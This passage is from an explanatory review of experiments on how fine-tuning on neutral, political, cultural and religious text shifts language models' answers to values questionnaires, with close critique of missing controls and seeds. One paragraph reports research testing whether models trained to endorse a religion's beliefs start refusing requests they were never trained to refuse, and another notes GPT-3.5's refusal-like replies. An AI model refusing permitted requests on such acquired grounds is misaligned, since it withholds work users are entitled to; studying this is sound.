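On average, Llama changed 41 per cent of its answers after neutral text and 43 per cent after political text. Mathematics changed slightly more answers than the political question sessions did.

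The pattern was similar on a second online quiz, 8 Values, which scores a respondent on four axes of 100 points each: equality against markets, nation against globe, liberty against authority, and tradition against progress. Neutral text significantly shifted 45 of the 64 average scores, and political text shifted 52. Between 26 and 44 per cent of answers changed, depending on the model. Because people do not revise their political views after reading mathematical formulae, Kamal and colleagues doubt that such quizzes measure a model's politics.

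### Whether the content was irrelevant

A count of significant shifts can't show that neutral and political text had the same effect, because shifts in opposite directions count the same. For example, a drug that raises blood pressure and one that lowers it would each add one significant change to the count.

In the classification task, film reviews moved Gemma's social score by 0.35 points, and political news moved it by 2.00 points the other way. Both shifts pass the 5 per cent threshold, the smaller one only just (p = 0.042), so each counts once in the table. Gemma's economic score moved by 0.005 points after the reviews and by 1.49 after the news. This task alone would suggest that political text has a large effect on the scores.

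The detailed results include a direct test of the gap between each neutral fine-tune and its political counterpart. Of the 30 gaps, 25 are significant at the 5 per cent level, as are 46 of 64 on 8 Values. Averaged over the 30 cases, scores ended 1.04 points from the original after neutral training and 1.12 points from it after political training, but the two fine-tuned models were 1.36 points apart. They had often moved in different directions. After training on general conversations, 72 per cent of Llama's changed answers moved right, while 74 per cent moved left after training on political conversations. Mistral's tradition score on 8 Values moved 16.9 points one way after training on mathematics and 10.3 points the other way after training on the political question sessions.

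The choice of dataset made a difference, but it is much less clear that political content was responsible, because the paired datasets also differ in register. Film reviews are personal and full of praise and scorn, while news articles are impersonal. Worked mathematics has little in common with politicians' answers to questions, even apart from the politics. If a model trained on news gives cooler answers than one trained on reviews, the cause might be the impersonal style of news writing.

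"Political" also describes the texts' topic, not their stance. The news articles were labelled left, right or centre, so absorbing their opinions would not have pushed a model in any single direction. The political conversations are a partial exception, because they record American voters talking with language models, and support for the right-leaning side had fallen afterwards. Llama's leftward movement is what one would expect if it had picked up that slant. Falcon's changes were also 75 per cent leftward after these conversations, but they were 73 per cent leftward after the general ones.

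Chance in the training runs is another possible cause. If every dataset had pushed a model about one point in a random direction, the resulting models would be about 1.5 points apart, close to the 1.36 in the data. Kamal and colleagues cannot rule this out, because they fine-tuned each model only once on nearly every dataset. The exception was the scientific papers, on which they trained each model with three different seeds. They judged the results equivalent and used a single seed for everything else, but they had compared the quality of the summaries, not the scores on the political quizzes. Even the summaries varied widely for Falcon, whose three runs scored 0.20, 0.48 and 0.46 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference summary. The low score came from the seed that they went on to use. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases in language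 models, notes that little research has examined how training randomness affects patterns of bias.

The significance tests do not make up for the missing runs. They treat the 80 quiz results from one fine-tuned model as separate observations, but the eight decoding settings gave nearly the same scores. The 80 results are worth closer to ten separate observations, all from one training run, so even a p-value of 10⁻¹⁴ gives no evidence of what another seed would have produced.

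Kamal and colleagues also tested a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, both at full precision and with its parameters rounded to 4 bits, the memory-saving form they used for the four main models. At full precision, political text moved both scores further than neutral text did, in the same direction, on all three tasks they tested. Neutral text moved the social score by 3.3 to 4.3 points and political text by 4.7 to 5.6. Neutral text therefore accounts for between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the shift that a before-and-after comparison would have attributed to political text. Film reviews moved the social score by 4.1 points at full precision, but by 3.8 points in the opposite direction when the parameters were rounded. If rounding can reverse the direction of a shift, the direction is weak evidence of what a model learned from the text it was trained on.

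### An earlier result from a gap-filling model

Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024), in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, had already found that the source of the training text mattered less than one might expect. They reworded 237 World Values Survey questions as sentences with a gap. One sentence, for example, could call doing interesting work either "important" or "unimportant". The model's answer was the filler to which it gave the higher probability. They tested the model in 13 languages, before and after fine-tuning it on one of several sources. Wikipedia sentences, the Bible and the Quran were available in Farsi, Korean, Hindi and Russian. English news came from the *New Yorker*, Reuters and Fox News, chosen to represent the left, the centre and the right.

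Fine-tuning on 2,000 sentences of news or Wikipedia changed between 7 and 35 per cent of the answers, depending on the languages involved. The same amount of scripture changed 9 to 43 per cent. Among the news sources, Reuters tended to change the most answers, although it was included as the neutral one. Increasing the training text to 10,000 sentences usually changed more answers. Choenni and colleagues concluded that the language and source of the text had a visible but minor effect on how many answers changed, compared with the amount of text.

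That conclusion is about how many answers changed. The direction of the changes depended more on the text. The Bible and the Quran pushed answers to Indonesian and Korean questions in different directions. The sources' effects also differed most on questions about religion, where the content of scripture should matter most.

Choenni and colleagues then traced the changes back to the training text using TRAK, a method that estimates how much each training example contributed to a given answer. They took the 100 most influential sentences for each change. The scriptures were parallel translations, so if meaning had caused a change, the same verses should have been influential whether the model was trained on them in Farsi or in Russian. Fewer than 5 per cent of the influential sentences matched. Choenni and colleagues suggest that the meaning of the text may not be the main reason for the shifts.

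The inference is weaker than it looks, because different verses can teach the same lesson. A model trained in Farsi might have learned respect for parents from one passage and a model trained in Russian from another. Better evidence against a role for meaning is that, for each test language, answers to the same questions tended to change whatever language the model had trained in. On average, only 14 per cent of the changes were specific to one training language. This would happen if the answer options for those questions had been nearly tied from the start, so that almost any training could change which one the model chose.

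These numbers are of limited use for judging today's chat models, because most of the analysis used mT5-small, which has 0.3 billion parameters. It is an encoder-decoder model, in which one part reads the whole input and another writes the output, and it was trained to fill in missing stretches of text. It had no instruction tuning, and its answers matched human survey answers poorly before any fine-tuning, so it had few settled opinions for new text to change. Today's chat models are far larger, predict the next word and are trained to answer questions. Kamal and colleagues' results suggest that the broad effect, in which unrelated text changes many answers, extends to small chat models. They did not vary the amount of text, so we can't tell from their experiment whether amount still matters more than source.

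### What "neutral" text brings with it

Fine-tuning on text that nobody chose for its values can still change how a model answers questions about values. *Value Drifts* (2025) followed models through the first stage of instruction tuning on two general-purpose sets of instructions and responses, WildChat (real users' conversations with GPT-3.5) and Alpaca. On immigration, WildChat raised a small Llama 3 model's probability of a neutral response by 0.38. Alpaca raised it by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive response by 0.15. The shifts came very early in training. *Value Drifts* attributes the WildChat result to GPT-3.5's tendency to give neutral, refusal-like responses. A research group that used ordinary assistant conversations as its control would therefore also be training its model on how the earlier assistant handled controversial topics.

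*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) shows how easily a comparison with the original model can mislead. Terry fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B on about a hundred examples each, all asking for the model's favourite sports team. One copy learned to name teams from the American South, and the other learned to name teams from coastal states. Terry expected the Southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal, and asked both copies nine political questions to be answered on a scale from 0 to 9.

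Both copies' ratings changed a lot from the original's, mostly in similar ways. The original rated its support for gay marriage at 9 with near certainty, while both copies sometimes answered 1. Both often gave the immigration enforcement agency ICE a 0, where the original gave it a 5. If Terry had trained only the Southern copy, the drop in support for gay marriage would have looked like strong evidence that the model had inferred regional values from a list of football teams. Terry suggests two more mundane explanations. The training may have taught the models to state opinions, which the original usually declined to do, or it may have made them less coherent. When Terry asked the Southern copy to explain a rating of 1 for gay marriage, it once replied that the rating should have been a 9.

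### What the untouched model can and cannot show

The size of the error depends on which direction neutral training pushes a model. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) wrote right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to the same 200 economics questions and trained a separate copy of Gemma 3 12B on each set. They then tested the copies on other subjects, such as criminal justice and health. In one test, GPT-4.1 rated the models' free-text answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left). In the other, the models had to choose between a right-leaning and a left-leaning option.

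| Training answers | Rating of free-text answers | Share of left-leaning choices |
|---|---|---|
| None (untouched model) | 0.582 | 0.386 |
| Balanced | 0.521 | 0.321 |
| Right-leaning | 0.543 | 0.207 |
| Left-leaning | 0.668 | 0.455 |

Training on right-leaning answers moved the free-text rating to the right by 0.039 compared with the untouched model, and the 95 per cent interval excludes zero. But training on balanced answers moved it further right, by 0.061, so this test shows no sign that the right-leaning content had any effect of its own. On the forced choices it did have one, a shift of 0.114 compared with the copy trained on balanced answers. Comparing with the untouched model exaggerates that shift, giving 0.179. For the left-leaning answers, the same comparison understates the shift on the forced choices, giving 0.069 instead of 0.134, because balanced training had pushed the model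 away from the left. Each copy had only one training run, so the exact figures could change with another seed.

The balanced copy is not a perfect reference either. Graham and colleagues suggest that balanced writing on economics may itself be right-leaning relative to a model that starts out on the left. The model may therefore have shifted because of the content of the balanced answers as well as the further training itself.

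The original model is still the right comparison for someone who only wants to know how a fine-tuned model will behave. A Confucian association replacing its old chatbot needs to know how much the advice to families will change, whatever the reason. But the comparison can't show whether the classics caused the change. Finding no change wouldn't show that the text had no effect either, since an effect of its values could cancel an opposite effect of further training. If Graham and colleagues' balanced training had pushed Gemma twice as far to the right, the left-leaning copy would have made about as many left-leaning choices as the original.

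A reference model trained on harmless text of the same kind avoids part of this problem. Kaplan fine-tuned models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and compared them with models trained only on correct medical advice, so that topic and format stayed the same. Kaplan also compared two samples from the same unchanged model to check the method for false positives. The harmful advice caused far larger shifts than the correct advice.

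Even this design can miss a change under some test conditions. One of Kaplan's models, Qwen3.5-9B, reasons step by step before it answers. With reasoning switched on, its answers were indistinguishable from those of the model trained on correct advice even when three-quarters of its training data was harmful, and a change appeared only at 90 per cent. With reasoning switched off, its answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. The models that Kamal and colleagues tested answer without a reasoning phase. Many current models reason first, so neutral text or a cultural corpus might appear to move their answers much less until an operator turns the reasoning off to save money.

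## What training on religious and cultural text has shown

Few researchers who fine-tune models on cultural text test stated values by asking the model what is right or important. More often, they ask factual questions about the culture, ask what a proverb means, or give the model a task, such as flagging comments that people in the culture would find offensive. They tend to describe a gain on any of these tests as better cultural alignment, but a model can gain knowledge or skill without taking a new position. For example, the Confucian association's model could get better at spotting insults to the elderly and still give the same advice about putting a father in a care home.

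### Knowledge

Training text contains more information about a culture's facts than about its opinions. Sahu and colleagues had a language model label 5.6 million texts from ten datasets by type of cultural content. In every dataset, the largest categories were factual knowledge and general references to things like food and holidays. Preferences, such as a user's remark about hating the Brexit vote, were a smaller category. Sahu and colleagues think this imbalance probably helps explain why models do better on cultural trivia than on questions about implicit preferences.

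The labels also show where cultural content is scarce. It appeared in 65 per cent of a multilingual sample of web text for pretraining, in 12 and 18 per cent of two popular post-training datasets, and in less than 1 per cent of a dataset for teaching step-by-step reasoning. These figures are rough, because people often disagree about what counts as cultural. Agreement among three human annotators ranged from 0.24 to 0.57 depending on the language, where 1 is perfect. Sahu and colleagues report that adding the labels to training data raised scores on cultural benchmarks. A label such as "general culture, Brazil" contains no value judgement, so a model can evidently improve on these benchmarks without training on new judgements about what is good.

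Proverbs and poems seem a more promising source of values because they contain a community's judgements. In *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Attia, Diab and Solorio (2026) tested whether learning to interpret such texts teaches a model about the culture. They fine-tuned separate copies of four small models, two built for Arabic and two multilingual, on 800 Arabic proverbs, 1,000 examples of Arabic poetry, or 1,000 questions about Arab customs. As a control, they fine-tuned further copies on 980 questions about Arabic language and grammar.

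Fine-tuning on proverbs or poetry did not improve average accuracy on a test of 180 questions about customs in six Arab countries. Across the four models, the average change was −0.19 points after proverbs and 0.00 after poetry. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.41 points after fine-tuning on grammar questions, the only training condition in which all four models improved on any test. Attia and colleagues suggest that the customs test depends more on general competence in Arabic than on cultural knowledge, although they note that grammar questions written by native speakers also contain some cultural content. Without the grammar control, a similar gain after training on proverbs would have looked like cultural learning.

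Poetry did help with a different kind of figurative language. Models trained on it gained 2.33 points on a test of 150 Egyptian idioms (95 per cent interval 0.39 to 4.28), while models trained on grammar lost 2.39. Attia and colleagues conclude that the poems taught something about non-literal meaning that more Arabic alone did not, but the evidence is weak. Most of the gain came from Llama, which improved by 6.9 points, while the other three models improved by an average of 0.8. The poetry gain was also the only significant result among twelve pairings of training text and test. If none of the pairings had a real effect, twelve independent tests would produce at least one significant result 46 per cent of the time. Each experiment ran three times, but only the order of the answer options changed between runs, so the results don't show how much the gain would vary if the models were fine-tuned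 again on the same poems.

The training format also matters. The models learned to explain a given proverb or poem, and no test measured whether they agreed with the proverb. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether training on proverbs alone would change a model's advice.

### Task performance

*From Surveys to Narratives* compares three genres of training text for the same ten cultures. It trained a separate LoRA add-on for each culture on World Values Survey answers, Wikipedia articles, a collection of social norms called NormAd, or combinations of them. The Wikipedia articles describe a culture from outside, for instance by saying where the Arab world lies and which religions its people have adopted. NormAd contains rules of etiquette, such as the Egyptian rule that the young defer to the old, and short stories in which somebody follows or breaks a rule.

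The main outcome was offensiveness detection. The models judged whether each of 68,607 texts from 59 datasets was offensive by the standards of the culture. The score was F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only when a model flags most of the offensive texts and few of the others.

To find out whether each add-on had learned its own culture, the researchers tested every add-on on every culture's texts and summarised the results in a measure called C-DIST:

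C-DIST = (1/n) × Σᵢ [ Mᵢᵢ / maxⱼ Mⱼᵢ ]

Here n is the number of cultures and Mⱼᵢ is the F1 of culture j's add-on on texts from culture i. For each culture, the formula divides the score of that culture's own add-on by the best score any add-on achieved on the same texts. It then averages these ratios. In an invented example with two cultures, the Korean add-on scores 36 on Korean texts and the Turkish one scores 40, so the ratio is 0.9. On Turkish texts, the Turkish add-on scores 30 and the Korean one scores 24, so the ratio is 1. C-DIST is the average, 0.95.

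The add-ons for other cultures serve as a control that most cultural fine-tunes lack. A Turkish add-on trained on survey answers has seen the same questions in the same format as the Korean one, and only the answers differ. If the Korean add-on does better on Korean texts, neither the format nor the extra training can be the reason. With survey answers alone, the add-ons trained for a culture were not reliably the best on that culture's texts, and Llama's C-DIST was 0.76. A single Llama add-on trained on the survey answers of all ten cultures also averaged 34.6 on the task, against 28.0 for the ten separate add-ons, so whatever the survey answers contributed was not specific to one culture.

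Adding the norms changed Llama's results but barely changed those of the other two models. The table shows averages over three seeds, except for the models that were not fine-tuned, whose scores come from a single prompt naming the country.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-DIST, survey answers | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| C-DIST, survey and norms | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
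| C-DIST, survey, norms and Wikipedia | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| F1, untouched model | 30.0 | 40.4 | 49.1 |
| F1, survey answers | 29.6 | 39.2 | 48.1 |
| F1, survey and norms | 40.9 | 40.0 | 47.7 |

For Gemma and Qwen, no mixture of cultural text beat the untouched model at the task. For Llama, the norms brought a gain of about 11 points over both the untouched model and the survey answers alone. Adding Wikipedia to the survey answers and norms lowered C-DIST in all three models to the level of the survey answers alone or below it. This does not fit well with the paper's conclusion that richer narratives keep cultures distinct.

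C-DIST is also flawed because it can be high when the add-ons barely differ. If all ten were identical, they would score the same on any one culture's texts, every ratio would be 1, and C-DIST would be a perfect 1.0. Qwen's 0.92 after survey training could therefore mean that each add-on specialises in its own culture or that the add-ons are nearly the same. Llama's rise to 0.89 is better evidence of specialisation, because the researchers also ranked the add-ons on each culture's texts. After training on the norms, the culture's own add-on ranked near the top more often, which would not happen if the add-ons were identical. The ranks do not show how large the differences were, though.

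The models partly learned how to give usable answers. Before fine-tuning, Llama gave unusable replies, such as nonsense or failures to follow the instruction, to 21.2 per cent of the offensiveness questions. Survey training cut that to 10.8 per cent, and it cut Gemma's and Qwen's unusable replies to zero. The researchers conclude that survey training improved instruction-following but not necessarily the understanding of cultural values. This does not explain Llama's gain from the norms, which lowered its unusable replies by only another 1.9 points while raising F1 by 11.

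The genre of the training text affected scores on a general-knowledge exam more than it affected any cultural measure. Gemma scored 45.3 on the exam after training on survey answers, 8.1 after training on norms alone, and 55.2 after training on both. The paper lists most of the replies from the norms-only model as unusable. Survey data, like an exam, pairs questions with short answers, while the norms are mostly prose, so training on prose alone may have weakened the model's tendency to answer briefly.

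Even Llama's gain was in skill. A person can learn what would offend a host without sharing the host's tastes, and the norms provide that kind of knowledge. They describe customs, such as Egyptians considering it impolite to show the sole of a shoe, without arguing for them. The survey answers are closer to statements of values, but they improved performance on the task less.

*Measuring Spiritual Values and Biases of Large Language Models* (2024) gave models a questionnaire with ten axes, such as pro- or anti-Catholic and atheistic or religious, and also trained a model further on religious literature. The training improved the model's detection of hate speech, but this is again a task rather than a measure of values. A model trained on more text about Hinduism may recognise insults to Hindus more often without any change in what it would recommend.

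### Stated values in ordinary corpora

Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked whether the form of a corpus predicts how much fine-tuning on it helps in *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness*. Their tests cover values, knowledge and norms. They took 9 to 13 datasets in each of Arabic, Chinese and Japanese, ranging from news and exams to social media and literature, and fine-tuned three models separately on each dataset. They compared datasets only within the same language, so language cannot explain the differences between them.

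Masoud and colleagues measured the variety of each dataset's vocabulary, how much its examples repeat one another and how similar they are in meaning, among other properties, and combined these measures into three summary scores. Some of the scores correlated with results on values. Japanese datasets with more varied wording tended to bring Llama closer to human answers on a values questionnaire (a correlation of 0.73), and Chinese datasets with higher scores for similarity of meaning tended to bring DeepSeek closer to human answers on questions from the World Values Survey (0.69). These correlations involve different measures, models and languages, and the intervals around them are very wide, running from 0.17 to 0.95 for the Japanese one. For Arabic alone, there are more than a hundred possible correlations across the models, tests and summary scores, and about one in twenty would look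 significant even if there were no real relationship. Masoud and colleagues present the correlations as descriptive.

Their second experiment had a better control. From each selected dataset they took the examples that ranked highest on a summary score, the examples that ranked lowest, and a random set of the same size, and trained a separate copy of the model on each. Differences between the models therefore can't be due to the amount of text, and the shared source keeps genre roughly constant. Selecting examples by score sometimes beat the random set, but the score that worked differed by language. In Arabic it was the third, which mostly reflects richness of vocabulary, and in Japanese it was the first, which mostly reflects meaning. The Chinese results were too weak to support a conclusion.

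*Beyond Training for Cultural Awareness*, the first version of the same paper, from February 2026, called the vocabulary-based component the most robust and selection by meaning "often neutral or harmful". The revised version drops the general claim and recommends selection by meaning for Japanese. The form of a corpus may well affect value scores, but nobody can yet say which feature of form is responsible. Topic could also explain the effect, since an example with a rich vocabulary may also be about something different.

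At ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference, one group presented models fine-tuned on native speakers' word associations, the words that come to mind when somebody hears a cue. A list such as "child: school, obedient, toys" (an invented example) has almost no register, since it has no sentences, narrator or solemn tone. The group reported that the models' answers to World Values Survey questions moved towards those of the speakers' culture. Register can hardly explain this change, but vocabulary can, because a model that has learned to link "child" with "obedient" may choose obedience from a list for that reason alone. Nothing in the list states that children ought to obey, so the result also shows how a model's stated values might change without training text that states any values. Training one copy on American associations and another on Chinese ones gives the same sort of control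 as the add-ons for other cultures, since any change the two copies share must come from the format or the extra training.

### Five religions and one untouched model

The experiment closest to the opening case is *Six Llamas*, which Neuman and colleagues published in April 2026. They compared an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B with five versions, each fine-tuned on the texts of one religion: Christianity, Islam, Judaism, Hinduism or Buddhism. All six models answered 17 prompts on moral questions at ten sampling temperatures. They agreed completely on the trolley problem and diverged on more contested questions. The unmodified model was the most consistent, at 88.3 per cent.

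Neuman and Coleman (2026) explain in *The Third Ambition* why the group builds models this way. They regard a language model as a "condensate" of the human text it was trained on, which social scientists can question much as they would a sample of people. Researchers can tell a model to draw only on its Hindi training data, for example, and its answers vary systematically with such instructions. But Neuman and Coleman call this method indirect, because a model does not store its training data in separate parts. They argue that swapping LoRA add-ons on one underlying model lets researchers attribute differences in behaviour more directly to the training data.

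That argument is sound but limited, because the Christian and Buddhist collections differ in subject, period, translators' vocabulary and typical form as well as doctrine. Each religion also has only one version of the model, so the two versions differ in the random choices made during training too.

#### What the trolley agreement is worth

Complete agreement on the trolley problem could mean that some moral judgements stay the same after any religious training, or that the problem is so famous that Llama's answer was fixed before fine-tuning. Either way, the agreement may hold only for the wording the researchers used.

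Later work by several of the same people gives reason for caution. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave 31 versions of the trolley problem to the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which had no added religious training. Fifteen versions varied the mechanism for diverting the trolley, and sixteen varied who the people were. The model recommended intervening in 19 versions, recommended against it in one, and gave no definite recommendation in the other 11. It also expressed less confidence in several versions that changed the people's identities. There was only one reply per version, so some of this variation is chance.

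If changing the details can take one untrained model from a clear verdict to none, agreement among six models on one wording is weaker evidence than it seems. Dasdan and colleagues also looked at which of the model's neurons were most active on each prompt, using automatically generated descriptions of what each neuron responds to. About 5 per cent of the recorded neurons had descriptions related to ethics, and in the trolley prompts some of the highest-ranked descriptions were about the physical setting, such as levers. They suggest that incidental words may activate associated features that change the verdict, but they have not tested this by altering the neurons. If they are right, a model fine-tuned on scripture could answer a question about "your neighbour" differently from one about "the person next door", so a comparison of religions would need several wordings of every question.

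#### What comparing the religions already shows

The five fine-tuned versions serve as controls for one another because all of them were trained further on religious prose. If the Muslim and Buddhist versions answer a contested question differently, neither fine-tuning itself nor a solemn tone common to all five text collections can explain the difference. Comparing a single religious model with the original model could not rule out these explanations.

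The comparison weakens the register explanation but doesn't rule it out, because scriptures differ in register. Talmudic argument proceeds by objection and reply, the Quran often addresses the reader directly, and many Buddhist texts are dialogues between a teacher and a pupil. Models that had learned only these different ways of arguing might still reach different conclusions. For example, a Jewish version that raised more objections could look more undecided without holding a different view.

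Chance can also produce divergence, most easily on contested questions. Suppose five copies of one model all lean 60 to 40 towards yes, and each answers ten times. In about six cases out of ten, at least one copy will say no more often than yes. (This assumes ordinary random sampling, and answers vary less at low temperatures.) Answers to the trolley problem would not vary in this way, because the model has a firm answer. We should therefore expect agreement on settled questions and divergence on contested ones whether or not the models learned anything from the religious texts. To separate the effect of the texts from chance, the researchers would have to train several versions on each collection and check whether two versions trained on Buddhist text resemble each other more than either resembles one trained on Hindu text.

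All five fine-tuned versions were less consistent than the untouched model, but here too the religious texts may not be the cause. Kamal and colleagues found that training on film reviews and mathematics also changed many of a model's answers, so any further training might cause some loss of consistency.

#### The missing corpus

The six models are the original and five versions of it, each fine-tuned on the texts of one religion. None was fine-tuned on secular text as a control, so any difference from the original that all five share could come from religious belief, scriptural language or training on any long text.

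Training on a secular corpus written in the style of scripture would separate the first two. A research group could write, or have a model write, a large collection of numbered verses about a subject with no religious content, such as building and maintaining canals. The verses would use archaic pronouns and include genealogies of engineers, parables about neglected locks and commandments on when to open a sluice. The group would then fine-tune a seventh Llama on them and give it the same 17 prompts.

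If the canal version answered the contested questions like the untouched model while the five religious versions all shifted in the same direction, the shift would have to come from the subject matter of the religious texts. If the canal version shifted with them, religious content would not be needed to explain the change, and an eighth version, trained on plain modern prose about canals, would show whether scriptural language was needed. The canal version could also land in between. A corpus full of commandments might make a model more deferential to rules in general, and, as with honorifics, it would be hard to say how much of that change is style and how much is value.

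Another control would keep the religion's beliefs but drop its style of writing. *ethics based refusals without ethics based refusal training*, a LessWrong post, describes an approach close to this. It involves training a model on ordinary chatbot answers that endorse the beliefs of Catholicism or an invented religion, then testing whether the model refuses requests it was never trained to refuse. The invented religion is useful because the model cannot have seen its scriptures in pretraining or already have opinions about it. The test measures behavior, which a questionnaire about values could miss.

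Besides training a seventh and an eighth Llama, researchers could train on a shuffled version of each religious collection. AtakanTekparmak did this in *Weird-SFT Religious Behavioral-Attribute LoRA Adapters* with short lists of religious habits that state no values. For *Six Llamas*, training on shuffled text would show how much of each version's distinctiveness comes from vocabulary such as "karma" or "covenant".

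## Experiments that vary only the wording or only the content

Researchers studying other subjects have used the kind of control text that *Six Llamas* lacked. They have trained models on moral dilemmas, chatbot replies, opinions about art and passages about animals, using texts that differ in one chosen respect. None of these experiments used a cultural corpus or crossed values with register in a full two-by-two design, but each rules out an explanation that a before-and-after comparison leaves open.

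### Ten ways to write about a trapped animal

In *Assert, don't describe*, Jasmine Brazilek and Harper Dunn asked which features of animal-welfare writing change a model's preferences. They built 1,000 matched pairs of passages, 100 for each of ten features. Both passages in a pair describe the same scenario in about 140 characters, but only one has the feature. The scenarios cover 100 topics, from fish farms and slaughterhouse audits to pets. In one pair for emotion words, a worker finds an animal stuck in a ventilation shaft, and the animal is "trembling, frightened" in one passage and "motionless" in the other.

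For each feature, they trained one LoRA adapter on the 100 passages that have it and another on the 100 that lack it. They repeated this with five seeds on two base models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, for 200 fine-tunes in all. Each feature's two sets of passages match in topic, length and number, so neither the subject nor further training can explain a difference between the two resulting adapters.

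Brazilek and Dunn first tried to trace the model's predictions back to individual training passages, but the effects shrank as they added pairs, and the largest ones changed sign. They then measured perplexity on questions about animal welfare. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts a text more accurately. Moral vocabulary and hedging seemed to have strong effects, and the other eight features had none.

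The perplexity result was misleading because the models had mostly become more familiar with the vocabulary of animal-welfare writing. The passages with moral vocabulary contained more of its common words, such as "cruelty", where the paired passages had words like "protocol". When Brazilek and Dunn wrote new pairs whose two versions shared nearly all of these words, the differences almost disappeared.

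For the final test, Brazilek and Dunn wrote 50 questions with two answers each and compared the average log-probability per token that a model gave the two answers. One question asks whether consumers should switch from caged to cage-free eggs. Both answers acknowledge that caged hens suffer, but one concludes that cage-free eggs are the right choice and the other that the cost outweighs the benefit. On average, the two answers to a question share about seven animal-welfare words, which make up 94% of the distinct animal-welfare words in either answer. If fine-tuning only makes words like "suffering" more probable, the model gains nothing on this test, because both answers become more probable together.

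### What the ten features did

The preference score is the log-probability per token of the pro-animal answer minus that of the other answer, averaged over the 50 questions. The table shows how much higher the score was after training on passages with the feature than after training on passages without it. Asterisks mark effects that are not statistically significant. The third column sorts the features by what changes in Brazilek and Dunn's example pairs.

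| Feature | Example (with / without) | What changes | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | "I" / "the crew member" | Register | +0.003* | None* |
| Narrative structure | A sequence of actions / a list of states | Register | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Concreteness | Claws scraping / movement in the duct | Register | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Temporal proximity | "Right now" / "Years ago" | Register, and the date | +0.069 | +0.069 |
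| Hedging | "possibly" trapped / trapped | Stance | −0.142 | −0.095 |
| Certainty | "conclusively confirmed" / "preliminary" | Stance | +0.192 | +0.013* |
| Evaluative stance | "admirable" work / work done on time | Stance | +0.164 | +0.039* |
| Moral vocabulary | "moral duty" / "protocol" | Content | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | "frightened" / "motionless" | Content | +0.171 | +0.043* |
| Harm intensity | Bleeding / resting | Content | +0.103 | +0.110 |

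Nine of the ten effects are significant on Llama but only six on Mistral, so the paper's headline count of nine applies only to Llama, the smaller model. All nine Llama effects remain significant when the threshold is divided by ten, to 0.005, to correct for the ten tests. On Mistral, harm intensity and concreteness remain significant, temporal proximity is right at the threshold, and hedging, narrative structure and moral vocabulary are no longer significant.

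The three content features change what a passage says. Describing the animal as bleeding instead of resting changes the facts. A text that calls freeing the animal a moral duty and one that cites contamination risk recommend the same act for different reasons, so the moral-vocabulary result shows models responding to value content rather than style.

The register features had mixed effects. Switching between first and third person is the cleanest change of wording in the set, and it had no detectable effect on either model. Telling events as a story strengthened the pro-animal preference in both models, although the effect on Mistral was less than a fifth of that on Llama. Concrete sensory detail weakened the preference in both. On Mistral it lowered the score by about as much as moral vocabulary raised it, so a change of register can shift the score as much as an explicit moral reason. But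 even these pairs are not perfectly matched in content. In the story version, a worker "carefully" begins to free the animal, while in the static version extraction is simply underway.

Brazilek and Dunn conclude that a model picks up a position when its training text asserts one, but the stance features do not clearly support this. In the example pairs, the hedged and confident claims are about whether an animal is in the shaft, not how people ought to treat it. Certainty had the largest effect on Llama, even though a sentence about sensor readings takes no position on animal welfare. The evaluative example praises the worker's competence.

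The wording of the test answers may explain part of this. Brazilek and Dunn acknowledge that the pro-animal answers tend to be more declarative, while the others more often concede a point before disagreeing. A model trained on confident sentences might therefore prefer the pro-animal answers for their wording. Researchers could check this by reversing the pattern in half the questions, so that the pro-animal answer concedes a point first, as in "Cage-free eggs cost more, but the suffering of hens matters more."

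Certainty and hedging are also near-opposites, so both tests compare confident text with tentative text. On Llama, the two confident corpora gave scores of 0.688 and 0.805, and the two tentative ones gave 0.496 and 0.663. Corpora of the same kind differed by 0.117 and 0.167, about as much as many of the effects in the table. Each condition used five training seeds but the same 100 passages every time. The small p-values are therefore strong evidence that one particular set of passages differs from another, but weaker evidence that the feature would have the same effect in newly written passages.

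### A preference that was already there

Before any fine-tuning, both models preferred the pro-animal answer on 48 of the 50 questions. Llama's score was 0.774, meaning the tokens of the pro-animal answer were about 2.2 times as probable as those of the alternative. Mistral's was 0.594, or about 1.8 times. An increase of 0.1 or 0.2 in these scores strengthens a preference the model already had, but may not change which answer it prefers. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether text can give a model a view it lacks or opposes.

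Most of the Llama fine-tunes weakened the preference. For the certainty feature, the confident passages lowered the score from 0.774 to 0.688, and the tentative versions lowered it to 0.496. A before-and-after comparison of the confident passages alone would miss this difference and suggest that confident writing about animals reduces concern for them. Of the ten feature-present corpora, only those with moral vocabulary, evaluative claims or severe harm left Llama above its starting score. On Mistral, seven of the ten raised the score, mostly by small amounts.

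The corpora were also tiny. A hundred passages of 140 characters come to roughly 2,300 words, and one pass through them in batches of two gives 50 parameter updates. Brazilek and Dunn think this is close to the minimum that can change the behavior of a model of Mistral's size, which may explain why Mistral's five largest effects were smaller in Llama. A cultural corpus of millions of words could have larger or different effects. The experiment also tested only base models choosing between prepared answers, so it doesn't show what an instruction-tuned model would write when a user asks about eggs.

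### Dilemmas from novels and invented dilemmas

A model can also acquire an assertive style without assertive text to copy. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Google's Gemma 4 4B to argue about moral dilemmas. A larger Gemma model extracted the dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Pride and Prejudice*. A logic program then kept the 156 in which a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both.

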